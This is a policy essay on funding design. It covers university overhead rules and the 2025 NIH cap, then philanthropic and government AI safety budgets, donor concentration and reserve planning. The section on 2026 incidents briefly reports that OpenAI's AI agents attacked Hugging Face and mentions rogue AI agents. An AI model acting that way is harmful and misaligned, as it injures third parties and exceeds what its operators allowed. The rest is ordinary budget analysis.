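Limits on the share of salary that grants can pay act most directly on hiring. Bourne proposed capping the share of an investigator's salary paid from research project grants at 90%, then lowering the cap by ten percentage points every five years until it reached 50%. A medical school with 300 investigators who each cost $200,000 a year and are paid entirely from grants would have to cover $6 million a year at first and $30 million a year after 20 years. A school that has to pay half of each salary indefinitely will hire more cautiously, and a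 scientist whose grant ends will keep half of her pay while she looks for another grant.

NSF already has a stricter limit, normally paying senior scientists for no more than two months a year across all its grants. Its funding rate also fell sharply between 1997 and 2006, as the agency put most of its growth into larger awards, so a salary limit evidently doesn't prevent crowding by itself. Schools could also get around a limit by hiring scientists under other job titles, or by paying their share of salaries out of overhead they would otherwise have spent on maintenance. Wealthy schools would find it much easier to comply than poor ones.

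No university is likely to adopt such a limit alone, because it would lose scientists to rivals that kept expanding. Bourne suspects that leading institutions stay silent because they expect weaker competitors to fail first. Whatever their motives, a funder can solve the competitive problem by applying one rule to everyone.

Limits on building debt are easier to introduce gradually, since the funder can apply them only to buildings that universities have not yet started. Suppose the new laboratories in the example cost $16 million a year in interest and depreciation, and the funder reimburses half. The university then pays $8 million a year even when every laboratory is full, so it will want a donor or a state government to commit money before it builds. It would also have a reason to rent space from a developer and charge the rent to the facilities pool, unless the rule covered rent too.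 Universities without rich donors would build less, even where the research was good.

Alberts and colleagues recommend changing three things together: full reimbursement of building loans, overhead on professors' salaries, and the rule that lets grants pay all of a salary. They want the government to phase in the changes over a decade, on a published timetable, because they expect them to do damage in the short run.

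### Evidence from earlier rules

In 1996 the government introduced Cost Accounting Standards, which required universities to separate direct from indirect costs consistently and restricted which expenses they could recover. Chicago Booth Review's *How to Make Federal Grant Money Go Further* (2026) reports a study by the accounting researcher Anthony Le and his coauthors, who found that the cost of research fell after universities adopted the standards, with no change in the number of publications or patents. Le attributes the savings more to better information than to closer policing, because the information helped NIH screen out applicants likely to spend money on things other than research.

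The study is good evidence that clearer accounts can save money without an obvious loss of output, though counts of papers and patents would miss a decline in harder-to-measure work. It provides less evidence about boom-and-bust cycles. The NIH doubling began two years after the standards took effect and still ended in a slump.

Many private foundations pay overhead of 15% or less, and universities still compete for their grants, as NIH pointed out when it proposed its own 15% cap. This shows only that universities would rather have those grants than not. A foundation that supplies a small part of a university's research money can pay less than the average cost because federal grants already cover most of the cost of the buildings. If the largest funder also paid less, nobody would be left to cover that cost.

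RAND modeled how UK universities might respond if UKRI paid a larger or smaller share of research costs while its total budget stayed fixed. RAND expects research-intensive universities to react little, because awards also bring them prestige and career advantages, which may explain why leading universities accept poor terms. Other universities' responses would depend more on their finances, and a lower rate might stop smaller ones from applying. A higher rate could increase demand and competition for grants, which fits the argument of Alberts and colleagues that generous reimbursement draws in applicants. RAND calls these findings exploratory because it had too little data for robust estimates.

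A cut in overhead might therefore shorten the queue for grants, but mostly by removing the applicants who could least afford it.

### The 15% cap of 2025

On Friday, February 7, 2025, NIH announced that it would cap overhead at 15% on new and existing grants, starting the following Monday. It expected to save more than $4 billion a year. The example university would have lost $160 million a year. If its other grants were like the one in the table, that would have been 22% of its federal research income. This is about twice the percentage by which NIH's budget fell, after inflation, between 2004 and 2007, and the loss would have come all at once instead of over three years.

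State attorneys general, medical schools and university associations sued at once. A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the policy temporarily and then, in April 2025, permanently. The First Circuit Court of Appeals upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. According to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that represented some of the plaintiffs, the court relied on a provision in NIH's yearly funding law that bars the agency from departing from negotiated rates. Congress wrote that provision in response to a 2017 attempt at a general cap. The judges also found that NIH had broken its own regulations, which allow exceptions only for a single award or a class of awards and require the agency to announce a change before making it.

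The administration did not ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling before the 90-day deadline passed in April 2026. It has since dropped its appeals over similar caps at the Department of Energy, NSF and the Defense Department, according to National Law Review's *When Agencies Play Ostrich*. In August 2026 a judge ordered the Defense Department to pay $450,447 of the universities' legal fees because the department had copied policies that courts had already blocked and had not addressed those rulings.

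Because the courts stopped the caps, the dispute provides no measurements of how a sudden cap affects laboratories. It does show how vulnerable such a policy can be to legal challenge. Every university has a reason to sue over a cap that saves money only by breaking commitments, and courts have a reason to act quickly if the cap takes effect within days. A cap on overhead for new buildings, phased in over ten years, would face weaker objections on both counts, but Congress would still need to change the law.

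The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 again proposed a 15% cap for NIH. Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs its health subcommittee, told Roll Call that they did not support the cap.

The White House budget office (OMB) then proposed a general rule on federal grants that would leave negotiated rates alone but reduce overhead in other ways. Zhang reports that it would have agencies prefer institutions with lower rates, "all else being equal," and would leave those decisions to political appointees. A university that built new laboratories and raised its rate would be more likely to lose close contests, which might slightly discourage building. A low rate can also reflect old buildings, cheap land or research that needs no laboratory. The proposal would also stop grants from paying for journal subscriptions and,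 in most cases, publication fees. COGR, AAU and APLU (2026), three associations of research universities, objected in a joint brief that these are necessary costs.

### The FAIR model

University associations have proposed their own replacement, the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model. Broadly, it would charge more of today's overhead, such as laboratory space and safety compliance, to the projects that use it, and keep a smaller general charge for the rest. It has no uniform cap. Its supporters want to show Congress where the money goes, which is hard to see under the present rate because costs are combined into two large pools.

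The model might help for the reason Le gives for the 1996 standards, which is that an agency can choose between projects more carefully when it can see what each one costs. It would do much less about booms and slumps, because grants would still pay for professors' salaries and for laboratory space, including its construction. A university could still expand in expectation of future grants, although the cost of the space would be easier to see.

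Congress has encouraged the FAIR model without adopting it. APLU's *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026) collects the relevant texts. The fiscal year 2026 funding laws keep the negotiated rates at NIH, NSF, NASA and the Departments of Energy, Commerce and Defense. The accompanying statements say that the model "merits further consideration" and tell OMB to discuss it with the appropriations committees. Zhang's *Congress Pushes Back on Trump Indirect Cost Caps* (2026) explains that the protective wording follows what Congress has included since 2017.

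Collins and Capito have said they are open to the model. OMB has objected that it might raise overhead payments to large organizations and leave the system as complicated as before. Erik Fatemi, a former Senate appropriations staff member, told Roll Call that agreement would be hard because so many kinds of institution receive NIH money. A research hospital, a state university and a small institute with no endowment have different costs to recover.

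The Defense Department's 2026 authorization law forbids it to change overhead rates until it certifies that it has worked with universities and others on an alternative. The alternative must lower every university's rate compared with 2025, pay for legitimate costs, and give institutions enough time to change their budgets and accounts. If OMB is right that the FAIR model would pay large organizations more, the model would fail the first condition.

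The other protections last only as long as yearly funding laws do. House committee bills for 2027 would keep the negotiated rates at NSF, NASA and the Departments of Energy and Commerce. The Senate's bills would hold agencies to their 2024 rates but would not block OMB's grant rule, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation. Education Week reports that Congress has suspended that rule until at least December 11, 2026, when the current stopgap funding law expires. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes OMB's preparations for another stopgap lasting until March 31. That would leave the choice between the present system, the FAIR model and a cap to the Congress that takes office in January.

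## Which designs suit philanthropic AI safety budgets

Overhead rules matter most to universities that need to fill laboratories, so they are less relevant to AI safety groups, few of which own buildings. Many of these groups are small nonprofits that depend on grants from a few donors. Those donors have recently begun giving much more, and far larger sums may follow, so the field is early in a surge.

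### Who pays in 2026

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

Many of these grants run for several years, so grantees do not spend all the money in the year Coefficient announces it. Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If Coefficient paid every grant in two equal yearly installments, starting in the year of the award, grantees would have received about $260 million in 2025 and $676 million in 2026. If new commitments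 then fell back to their 2025 level, payments would stay at $676 million in 2027 and fall 48% in 2028. A nonprofit that tracked commitments as well as its own bank balance would have about a year's warning.

The other regular donors are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mostly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gives tens of millions of dollars a year. Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, started an AI safety program in 2025 with about $10 million. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, expects to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, but will divide that among life sciences, jobs, community programs and "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for AI. Only part of the AI resilience money is likely to go to AI safety research.

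If these other donors committed between $200 million and $400 million to AI safety in 2026, Coefficient would supply between 71% and 83% of the philanthropic total. The range for the other donors is a guess, but Coefficient would supply most of the total at any plausible figure. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million across all its causes from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but a grantee still depends on the judgment of a single staff whichever donor the money comes from.

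### Pledges and share prices

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company keeps about $117 billion of what it raised (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), and none of that is charitable money. The charitable money would come from shareholders. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company has also promised 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, whose stake Anthropic says will be structured to increase as the company grows.

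The value of these promises depends on one share price. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that each co-founder was worth $3.7 billion, which made their 80% pledges worth about $21 billion together. Ten months later, the pledges were worth more than five times as much. Before the listing, Sophia and Sultan, in *Anthropic, Musk outline dueling approaches to AI-era philanthropy*, put the 5% fund at $75 billion to $100 billion, depending on the valuation. The table shows how an 80% fall from the offer price would affect the value of these promises.

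| Promise | At the offer price | After an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | $22 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion | $15 billion |
| Yearly AI safety money, if a tenth of both went to the field and donors spent 10% of that each year | $1.87 billion | $0.37 billion |

The last row rests on unconfirmed assumptions. Neither the co-founders nor the fund has promised a share to AI safety, and the people around Anthropic also care about global health and animal welfare. Coefficient itself has promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that buys mosquito nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The timing is also uncertain, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Transformer's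 *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes staff who are reluctant to sell because they think the company is undervalued. Waiting for a higher price delays their giving and exposes them to more risk.

Promises from the OpenAI Foundation need the same care. The Foundation made $40.5 million of grants from its $50 million People-First AI Fund within about three months of announcing it, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, though the money went to community groups, not safety research. Its $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience would take 25 years to pay out if the Foundation spent the whole $1 billion it plans for the next year on those two causes and kept to that pace.

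How much AI safety money depends on AI companies' shares therefore varies with what one counts. Most of this year's grants come from the fortune Moskovitz made at Facebook, although he and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic and have moved that stake into a nonprofit. Almost all of the expected growth depends on Anthropic and OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave of giving at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock market listings. If one also counts Google and Facebook's parent company, Meta, which are both spending heavily on AI, nearly the whole budget depends on the prices of AI-related shares.

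### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The field has been through one bust. In February 2022 the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the FTX Future Fund and said it would give at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honor many of the grants it had promised. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, puts the fund's grants at $132 million, including about $32 million for AI safety, but these figures are unverified.

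Grantees that had already received their money were also at risk. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate sue to recover payments made in the two years before the collapse if the company was insolvent and got nothing of equal value in return. A gift easily meets the second condition. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several organizations working on AI risk, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX sources in 2022. Groups that had spent their grants on salaries did not know for months whether they would have to repay the money.

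Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also helped. But Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the same area while it reconsidered its standards, partly because a large donor had vanished and partly because its own assets had shrunk in a year when Meta's shares lost more than 60% of their value. So even in 2022, the donor of last resort was short of money at the same time as the people who needed it.

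The $32 million loss was small by today's standards, equal to about 12 days of Coefficient's expected commitments for 2026. Other donors could largely cover it, but none could cover the loss of Coefficient. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity funding research on wild animals, told the Associated Press that donors and charities in the effective altruism movement, which also supports much AI safety work, have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. However, AI safety's reliance on a single funder has probably grown.

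FTX's bankruptcy estate owned a large stake in Anthropic, which it sold to pay creditors. Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation bought just under 50,000 of the shares.

### How fast a donor should spend

Coefficient gives two reasons for its pace. It thinks transformative AI, which would change society about as much as industrialization did, may arrive within a few years. It also expects more money from other donors and wants organizations to be ready to use it. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so in its view money now is worth more than money in two years. This argument favors starting early but does not show how large the first increase should be, since an organization that needs time to grow cannot use six times its old budget at once.

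Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) models how quickly a group of donors should spend its capital. The capital earns a return, and each year the group spends some of it on research and some on influence, such as relationships with AI developers and governments. Research and influence both accumulate with diminishing returns and lose value over time, as old findings go out of date. Advanced AI arrives on an uncertain date, and the research and influence accumulated by then determine the chance that things go well. The model finds the spending path that maximizes this chance. Cook and Corlouer concluded that donors should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%, and estimated that the community was spending at most 3%.

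A simpler version shows why the expected date matters so much. Let p be the chance that transformative AI arrives in any given year, after which money for safety research no longer helps, and let r be the yearly return on investments. Suppose that doubling a year's spending always adds the same amount of value, whatever the starting level. A dollar is then worth 1/s in a year when the donor spends s. If she saves it, she has 1 + r dollars next year, but they are useful only if AI has not arrived, which has a chance of 1 − p. She gains nothing by moving money between the years when

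1/s = (1 − p)(1 + r)/s′

where s′ is next year's spending. Spending therefore changes by a factor of (1 − p)(1 + r) each year, and the donor achieves this by always spending a share p of her capital. A donor with $10 billion and a 7% return would do the following.

| Average wait for transformative AI | Share spent each year | Spending in year 1 | Spending in year 6, if it has not arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
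| 20 years | 5% | $500 million | $543 million |
| 10 years | 10% | $1,000 million | $828 million |
| 5 years | 20% | $2,000 million | $919 million |

The best schedule for the donor who expects AI soonest starts with four times the patient donor's spending, then cuts it by more than half in five years if AI doesn't arrive when she expected. This boom and bust is optimal in the formula because it leaves out hiring costs and researchers' careers. If each additional newcomer costs more to absorb, as in the ramp-up examples, the donor should spend less in the first year and also has a reason to avoid a steep fall later.

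*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a related problem, in which an AI company under a regulator's limits divides its computing power ("compute") among customers, safety research and making its models more capable. Safety work lowers the danger at every later stage, so the company does best to do more of it early. At the baseline settings, front-loading safety compute taken from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. These percentages come from assumptions that Gan chose, not from measurement. Compute is also easier to front-load than a workforce.

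### The case for holding some money back

The economist Philip Trammell has argued that patient donors should invest while impatient ones pay for today's needs, because the invested money grows and the donor learns more about what works. Growth alone does not justify waiting if there is a 20% chance that the saved money ends up worth nothing. A saved dollar then has an 80% chance of becoming $1.07, so its expected value is about 86 cents.

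Cheaper research could reverse that. If AI systems halved the cost of a unit of safety research every year, the saved dollar would buy as much as $2.14 buys now, and would be worth about $1.71 after allowing for the risk that it comes too late. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss a similar reason in their case for spending charitable money on AI labor during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI. The plan works only if donors can buy that labor when they need it. AI companies might keep their best systems for themselves, or everyone might bid for the same computers in the same few months. The plan also requires knowing which research to give the AI systems, which people learn by doing research beforehand.

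Donors should consider how much difference their money would make under each AI timeline, as well as how likely that timeline is. If transformative AI is 18 months away, a new organization might spend the first year hiring. If it is ten years away, the same grant can train people who then train others. So a donor who thinks the shorter timeline is more likely may still reasonably give much of her money to projects that pay off over the longer one.

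The strongest practical limit on spending is a shortage of people. Coefficient says that staff time is its main constraint and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It has shortened its investigations so that a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Shorter investigations let each grantmaker handle more grants but leave fewer chances to notice that the weakest grants are getting worse.

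Mentors are scarcer still, because new ones take years to train. Suppose 100 researchers can supervise, each takes on one newcomer a year, and a newcomer can supervise after three years. If nobody leaves, the field has 200 people after one year, 300 after two, 400 after three and 600 after four. Coefficient's yearly commitments have risen about sixfold in two years, while this field would only have tripled in that time. Experienced scientists from other fields can narrow the gap. Money that the field cannot spend on adding well-supervised researchers has to go to higher salaries, more compute or poorly supervised people. Coefficient encourages its grantees to raise salaries and buy more compute, which may be the best use of the money but does not add many researchers.

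### What differs from biomedicine

AI safety researchers who lose a grant can move to AI companies, which employ safety researchers and pay well for the same skills, whereas a postdoc in a narrow branch of biology may have few other employers. New entrants also often train for months rather than the five or more years a doctorate takes, so fewer people are partway through training when openings fall. For both reasons, a bust should be shorter and less damaging than the one after the NIH doubling.

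But the companies would probably stop hiring in the same event that shrinks the donors' wealth, so displaced researchers would be looking for work at the same time as the companies' own staff. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. The 10% figure is a hunch with no track record behind it, but if it is about right, the chance over five years is roughly 23%. Even when companies are hiring, a donor may not like the outcome, since some researchers who leave safety nonprofits would end up making AI more capable.

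Another commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. This is partly right for an industry-wide stall, but wrong if a single company collapses while others continue. Chen also raises the second case when he imagines a government shutting down Anthropic and favoring a rival.

Small nonprofits are more fragile than universities. A medical school can pay a professor for a year from tuition or patient income, while a nonprofit with 30 staff and six months of cash has to start laying people off in the fourth or fifth month. But the nonprofit has no 30-year building loan and can shrink without leaving an empty laboratory block.

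The most useful difference between AI safety groups and biomedical laboratories is spending on compute. A safety group that spends a third of its budget on computing power and AI research agents can cut that third in a month without laying anyone off. Biomedical laboratories can cut some spending this way, such as supplies, but most of their costs are for people. Cutting compute does harm research, sometimes badly, and a group that has signed a three-year contract for compute can't cut it quickly.

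### Judging the designs

Staged growth suits this field well if donors apply it to staff posts and let compute spending change more freely. It requires reviewers who are not grantees to check that the newest work is as good as the last, and such reviewers are scarce in a small field. It also requires donors to talk to each other. If five new donors each raise their support for the same group by a cautious $5 million a year, the group has to absorb an extra $25 million a year.

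Multi-year grants paid up front protect grantees if a donor changes her mind or loses wealth. They would not have fully protected FTX's grantees, because the bankruptcy estate could demand the money back, but that risk is small when a donor is solvent and earned her shares honestly. The bigger weakness is that a plan written in 2026 may be out of date by 2028, so paying two years in advance makes more sense than paying five. The donor could then pay for another year at the end of each year, so that a good group always has at least 12 months of funding in hand. The only extra cost is one additional year of payments at the start, unless the grant grows.

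A donor can get much the same protection by holding her own reserve, but only if it is in cash or government bonds. A reserve of AI shares would lose value when she needed to draw on it.

Announced exits suit donors that others are willing and able to replace, and at present nobody could replace Coefficient quickly. If it supplies $1 billion a year and everyone else $300 million, and the others take eight years to fill the gap at an even pace, its final grant would be $3.5 billion under the earlier formula for exit grants. New Anthropic donors might fill the gap much faster, but the field would then depend more heavily on Anthropic's share price. Notice from a large donor is more useful for individual programs than for the whole field. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new alignment research organization called Resolution, is about 16% of what it expects to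 commit this year. An organization built to that size with one grant should know from the start when its next review is and how much time it would have to shrink if funding ended.

A partial endowment has a narrower use, since little of the money would reach researchers in time if transformative AI is five or ten years away. It could support a few things the field will need under almost any timeline, such as a public archive of safety tests, and keep them independent of the companies they examine. That independence would require selling the endowment's AI shares. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is designed to increase its stake as Anthropic grows, which may make it richer but concentrates its risk.

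Overhead terms matter least because most of the field's growth is in nonprofits, where a donor can fund the whole budget. Commitments that outlast the grant, such as a ten-year office lease or a long compute contract, deserve the donor's attention because they play the role that building loans played at universities. A tight overhead cap also keeps a nonprofit from saving. The donor would do better to let it add, say, 10% to each grant for a reserve and check the balance every year. After four years, the reserve would cover nearly five months of spending if the budget stayed level.

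### A budget of $300 million a year

A hypothetical donor holds $3 billion in the shares of one AI company and expects transformative AI in about ten years. Under the simple rule above, she spends 10% a year, or $300 million. Her shares grow by about 11% a year, just enough to keep her spending at $300 million a year. Each research post costs $500,000 a year, excluding compute. She adds fewer posts at each step and puts the money she cannot yet spend on them into a cash reserve.

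| Year | Posts | Compute and AI agents | Paid into the reserve | Total | Number of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $60 million | $140 million | $300 million | 200 |
| 2 | $140 million | $80 million | $80 million | $300 million | 280 |
| 3 | $170 million | $100 million | $30 million | $300 million | 340 |
| 4 | $190 million | $110 million | 0 | $300 million | 380 |
| 5 | $200 million | $100 million | 0 | $300 million | 400 |

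If 10% of researchers leave each year, there are 100 openings in year 2, 88 in year 3, 74 in year 4, 58 in year 5, and 40 a year after that. By year 5 the reserve holds $250 million, enough to pay for all 400 posts for 15 months.

Then the shares fall by 80% at the start of year 6, and her 10% is worth only $60 million a year. With no reserve, she could keep about 100 posts and a little compute. She would have to cut 300 posts in one year, and only 40 people would have left anyway, so 260 would lose their jobs. With the reserve, she can do this instead.

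| Year | New giving | From the reserve | Posts | Compute and AI agents | Number of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $60 million | $130 million | $160 million | $30 million | 320 |
| 7 | $60 million | $85 million | $120 million | $25 million | 240 |
| 8 | $60 million | $35 million | $80 million | $15 million | 160 |
| 9 | $60 million | 0 | $50 million | $10 million | 100 |

The field still shrinks to 100 posts. But the first year's cuts are 70% for compute and 20% for posts, and 40 people lose their jobs that year instead of 260. Over the four years, 188 people lose their jobs, because more of the reduction comes from people who would have left anyway.

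Holding the $250 million in reserve means forgoing 500 researcher-years in the first three years, if the field could have found and supervised that many more people. In that case, a donor who expects transformative AI in three years should not build a reserve this large. A donor who expects a ten-year wait gives up less than this suggests, because she can spend the whole reserve on compute and AI labor if she comes to believe transformative AI is close. She has to decide in advance what evidence would persuade her, or she may hold the money until it is no longer useful.

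She could also sell half the shares at the start and buy a broad mix of other investments. If those kept their value in the crash, her giving would fall to $180 million a year instead of $60 million. She could then pay for 320 posts and $20 million of compute without drawing on a reserve. If the crash also cut the value of her other investments by 30%, she would have $135 million a year and would need a reserve perhaps a third as large. Some Anthropic employees told one of Chen's commenters that an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy. Diversifying would help less in that case, and many of them will not be able to sell most of their own shares until the spring.

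## Which designs suit government AI safety budgets

A crash in AI shares would hurt a public budget much less than a donor's fortune, but most governments cannot commit funding beyond the next budget or election. Their AI safety budgets are also small. The UK's institute, probably the best funded of its kind, gets about $80 million a year, while Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

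### What governments have promised, and for how long

The UK AI Security Institute tests powerful AI models before companies release them and pays for outside research. The UK's science and technology department gave it £66 million for 2025–26 and planned a flat £60 million a year from then until March 2030 (DSIT, 2025). Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported the four-year total of £240 million, which amounts to a 9% cut followed by a freeze. If costs rise by 2.7% a year, the final year's £60 million will buy 18% less than the £66 million did. The institute is a directorate of the department, so ministers could shrink or close it without changing a law.

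The US counterpart began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and recently renamed it again, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence". It has received $10 million a year for three consecutive years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress's instructions for 2026 reserve "no less than" $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the center's parent, but only "up to" $10 million for the center, as Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill* quotes them.

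The administration has changed the center a great deal without cutting that sum. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The center has no permanent leader. A stable budget line therefore keeps the center funded but doesn't protect its work from changes like these.

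Other public money comes through fixed-term programs. Canada set up its AI Safety Institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. NSF planned about $20 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a 2023 call for research on machine learning that stays safe in unfamiliar conditions. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds each of its programs for a few years, including those on making AI harder to deceive.

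The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission duties that its AI Office carries out. A future Commission could reorganize the office but could not drop the work without new legislation. The EU's research money comes mainly through Horizon Europe, which runs from 2021 to 2027. In late 2025, DSIT described the successor program's budget as still uncertain.

| Public money | Amount | Period | Who can end it |
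|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | To March 2030 for the yearly sum | Ministers |
| US center | Up to $10 million a year | One fiscal year at a time | Congress or the administration |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | The federal government |
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | About $20 million planned | Awards planned for 2023 and 2024 | Ended by design |
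| Horizon Europe | Set by seven-year EU budget | 2021–2027 | Member states and the European Parliament |

### Money after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More incidents followed, and in October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and larger sums for defense against biological and cyber threats. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. They were probably not the only cause, since the industry group techUK had already asked for a bigger institute budget.

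techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts more than £415 million for AI security in the whole package, of which the institute's money is 29%. A further £40 million will set up a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). So most of the new money will pay for defending against AI misuse and accidents, and much less for research on making AI systems behave as intended.

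The United States had provided no new money by the end of November. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September commits them to voluntary standards and independent auditors, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The new Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal policy. It has until about the beginning of February to report on AI risks and is meant to improve the response to incidents under existing authorities, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

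Congress has discussed larger sums for the center without providing them. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would establish the center in law with $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say what the center needed. By November, the House AI bill that Republicans hoped to pass before the new Congress would have authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Even if the bill passed, Congress might provide much less, as it has for NSF.

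However, the Senate committee's proposal for 2027 includes $1.1 billion for NIST, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, compared with $1.85 billion in 2026. If the two figures cover the same accounts, that is a cut of about 40%, and the center would have to grow while its parent agency's budget shrank.

The new Congress may be more generous with AI safety funding. Democrats won both chambers, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdiction, and they have so far mostly promised investigations.

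### After a call closes

NSF ran the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and in autumn 2023 announced 11 first-round grants totaling $10.9 million. Three- or four-year grants from that round run out in 2026 or 2027, so their holders have had to look for new grants after funding conditions have changed.

The 11 grantees could most obviously seek further funding from NSF's ordinary computing programs, where safety projects compete with everything else in the field. If each sent in one proposal and did no better than average, about two would succeed at NSF's current funding rate of 19%, and probably one or none at the 7% expected under the White House's 2027 request. They should do better than average because they have already won a competition, but the call reserved no further funding for its best results.

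DARPA suits only projects that match one of its current programs. The AI Safety Fund, which the industry's Frontier Model Forum helps run, made 11 grants totaling more than $5 million, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund asked for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, so a project on proving that a robot's controller is safe, for example, would have been a poor fit. Open Philanthropy opened its own $40 million call for technical AI safety research in 2025, so the most likely next funder for many grantees was one that had helped pay for their first grant.

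The UK's Alignment Project was another possible design. The AI Security Institute launched it in 2025 with government, company and charitable partners to fund research on alignment, or making AI systems act as their designers intend. The initial £15 million was a large sum for the specialty. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight research the year before. The first round eventually awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

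Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reported in early 2026 that a second funding round would open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's website for the project, *The Alignment Project*, now lists applications as closed and a similar program in 2026 as "unlikely", though the institute expects to run other academic grant programs. The institute's 2026–27 budget had been public since October 2025, but a research group that planned a hire around the summer round still lost its chance. A published calendar of funding calls is therefore as necessary as a budget for the institute that runs them.

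A funder could prevent much of the boom-and-bust cycle by promising, when it opens a call, that the best tenth or fifth of projects can apply for renewal on a stated date. Reserving a fifth of a $20 million program for renewals would leave $4 million less for first grants.

### A growth path in a spending review

The UK sets departmental budgets for several years at a time in spending reviews, so it can write a growth path into its plans without new legislation. DSIT has done so for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research, including a £59 million program on AI safety. ARIA's budget is £184 million in 2025–26, then £220 million, £300 million, £300 million and £400 million over the next four years. The steps are uneven for no visible reason. Steady growth of about 21% a year would have reached the same £400 million and cost only £4 million more in total.

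A spending review can also schedule a rise and a fall in advance. DSIT plans to more than double research spending at the Office for Life Sciences by 2027–28 and then cut it nearly in half within two years, because a large health study will have finished recruiting.

The AI Security Institute's extra £120 million has no such schedule yet. The Treasury gave a three-year period for new money at the AI Economics Institute, but none for this. If the AI Security Institute spent the money over the three years to March 2030, its budget would rise from £60 million a year to an average of £100 million.

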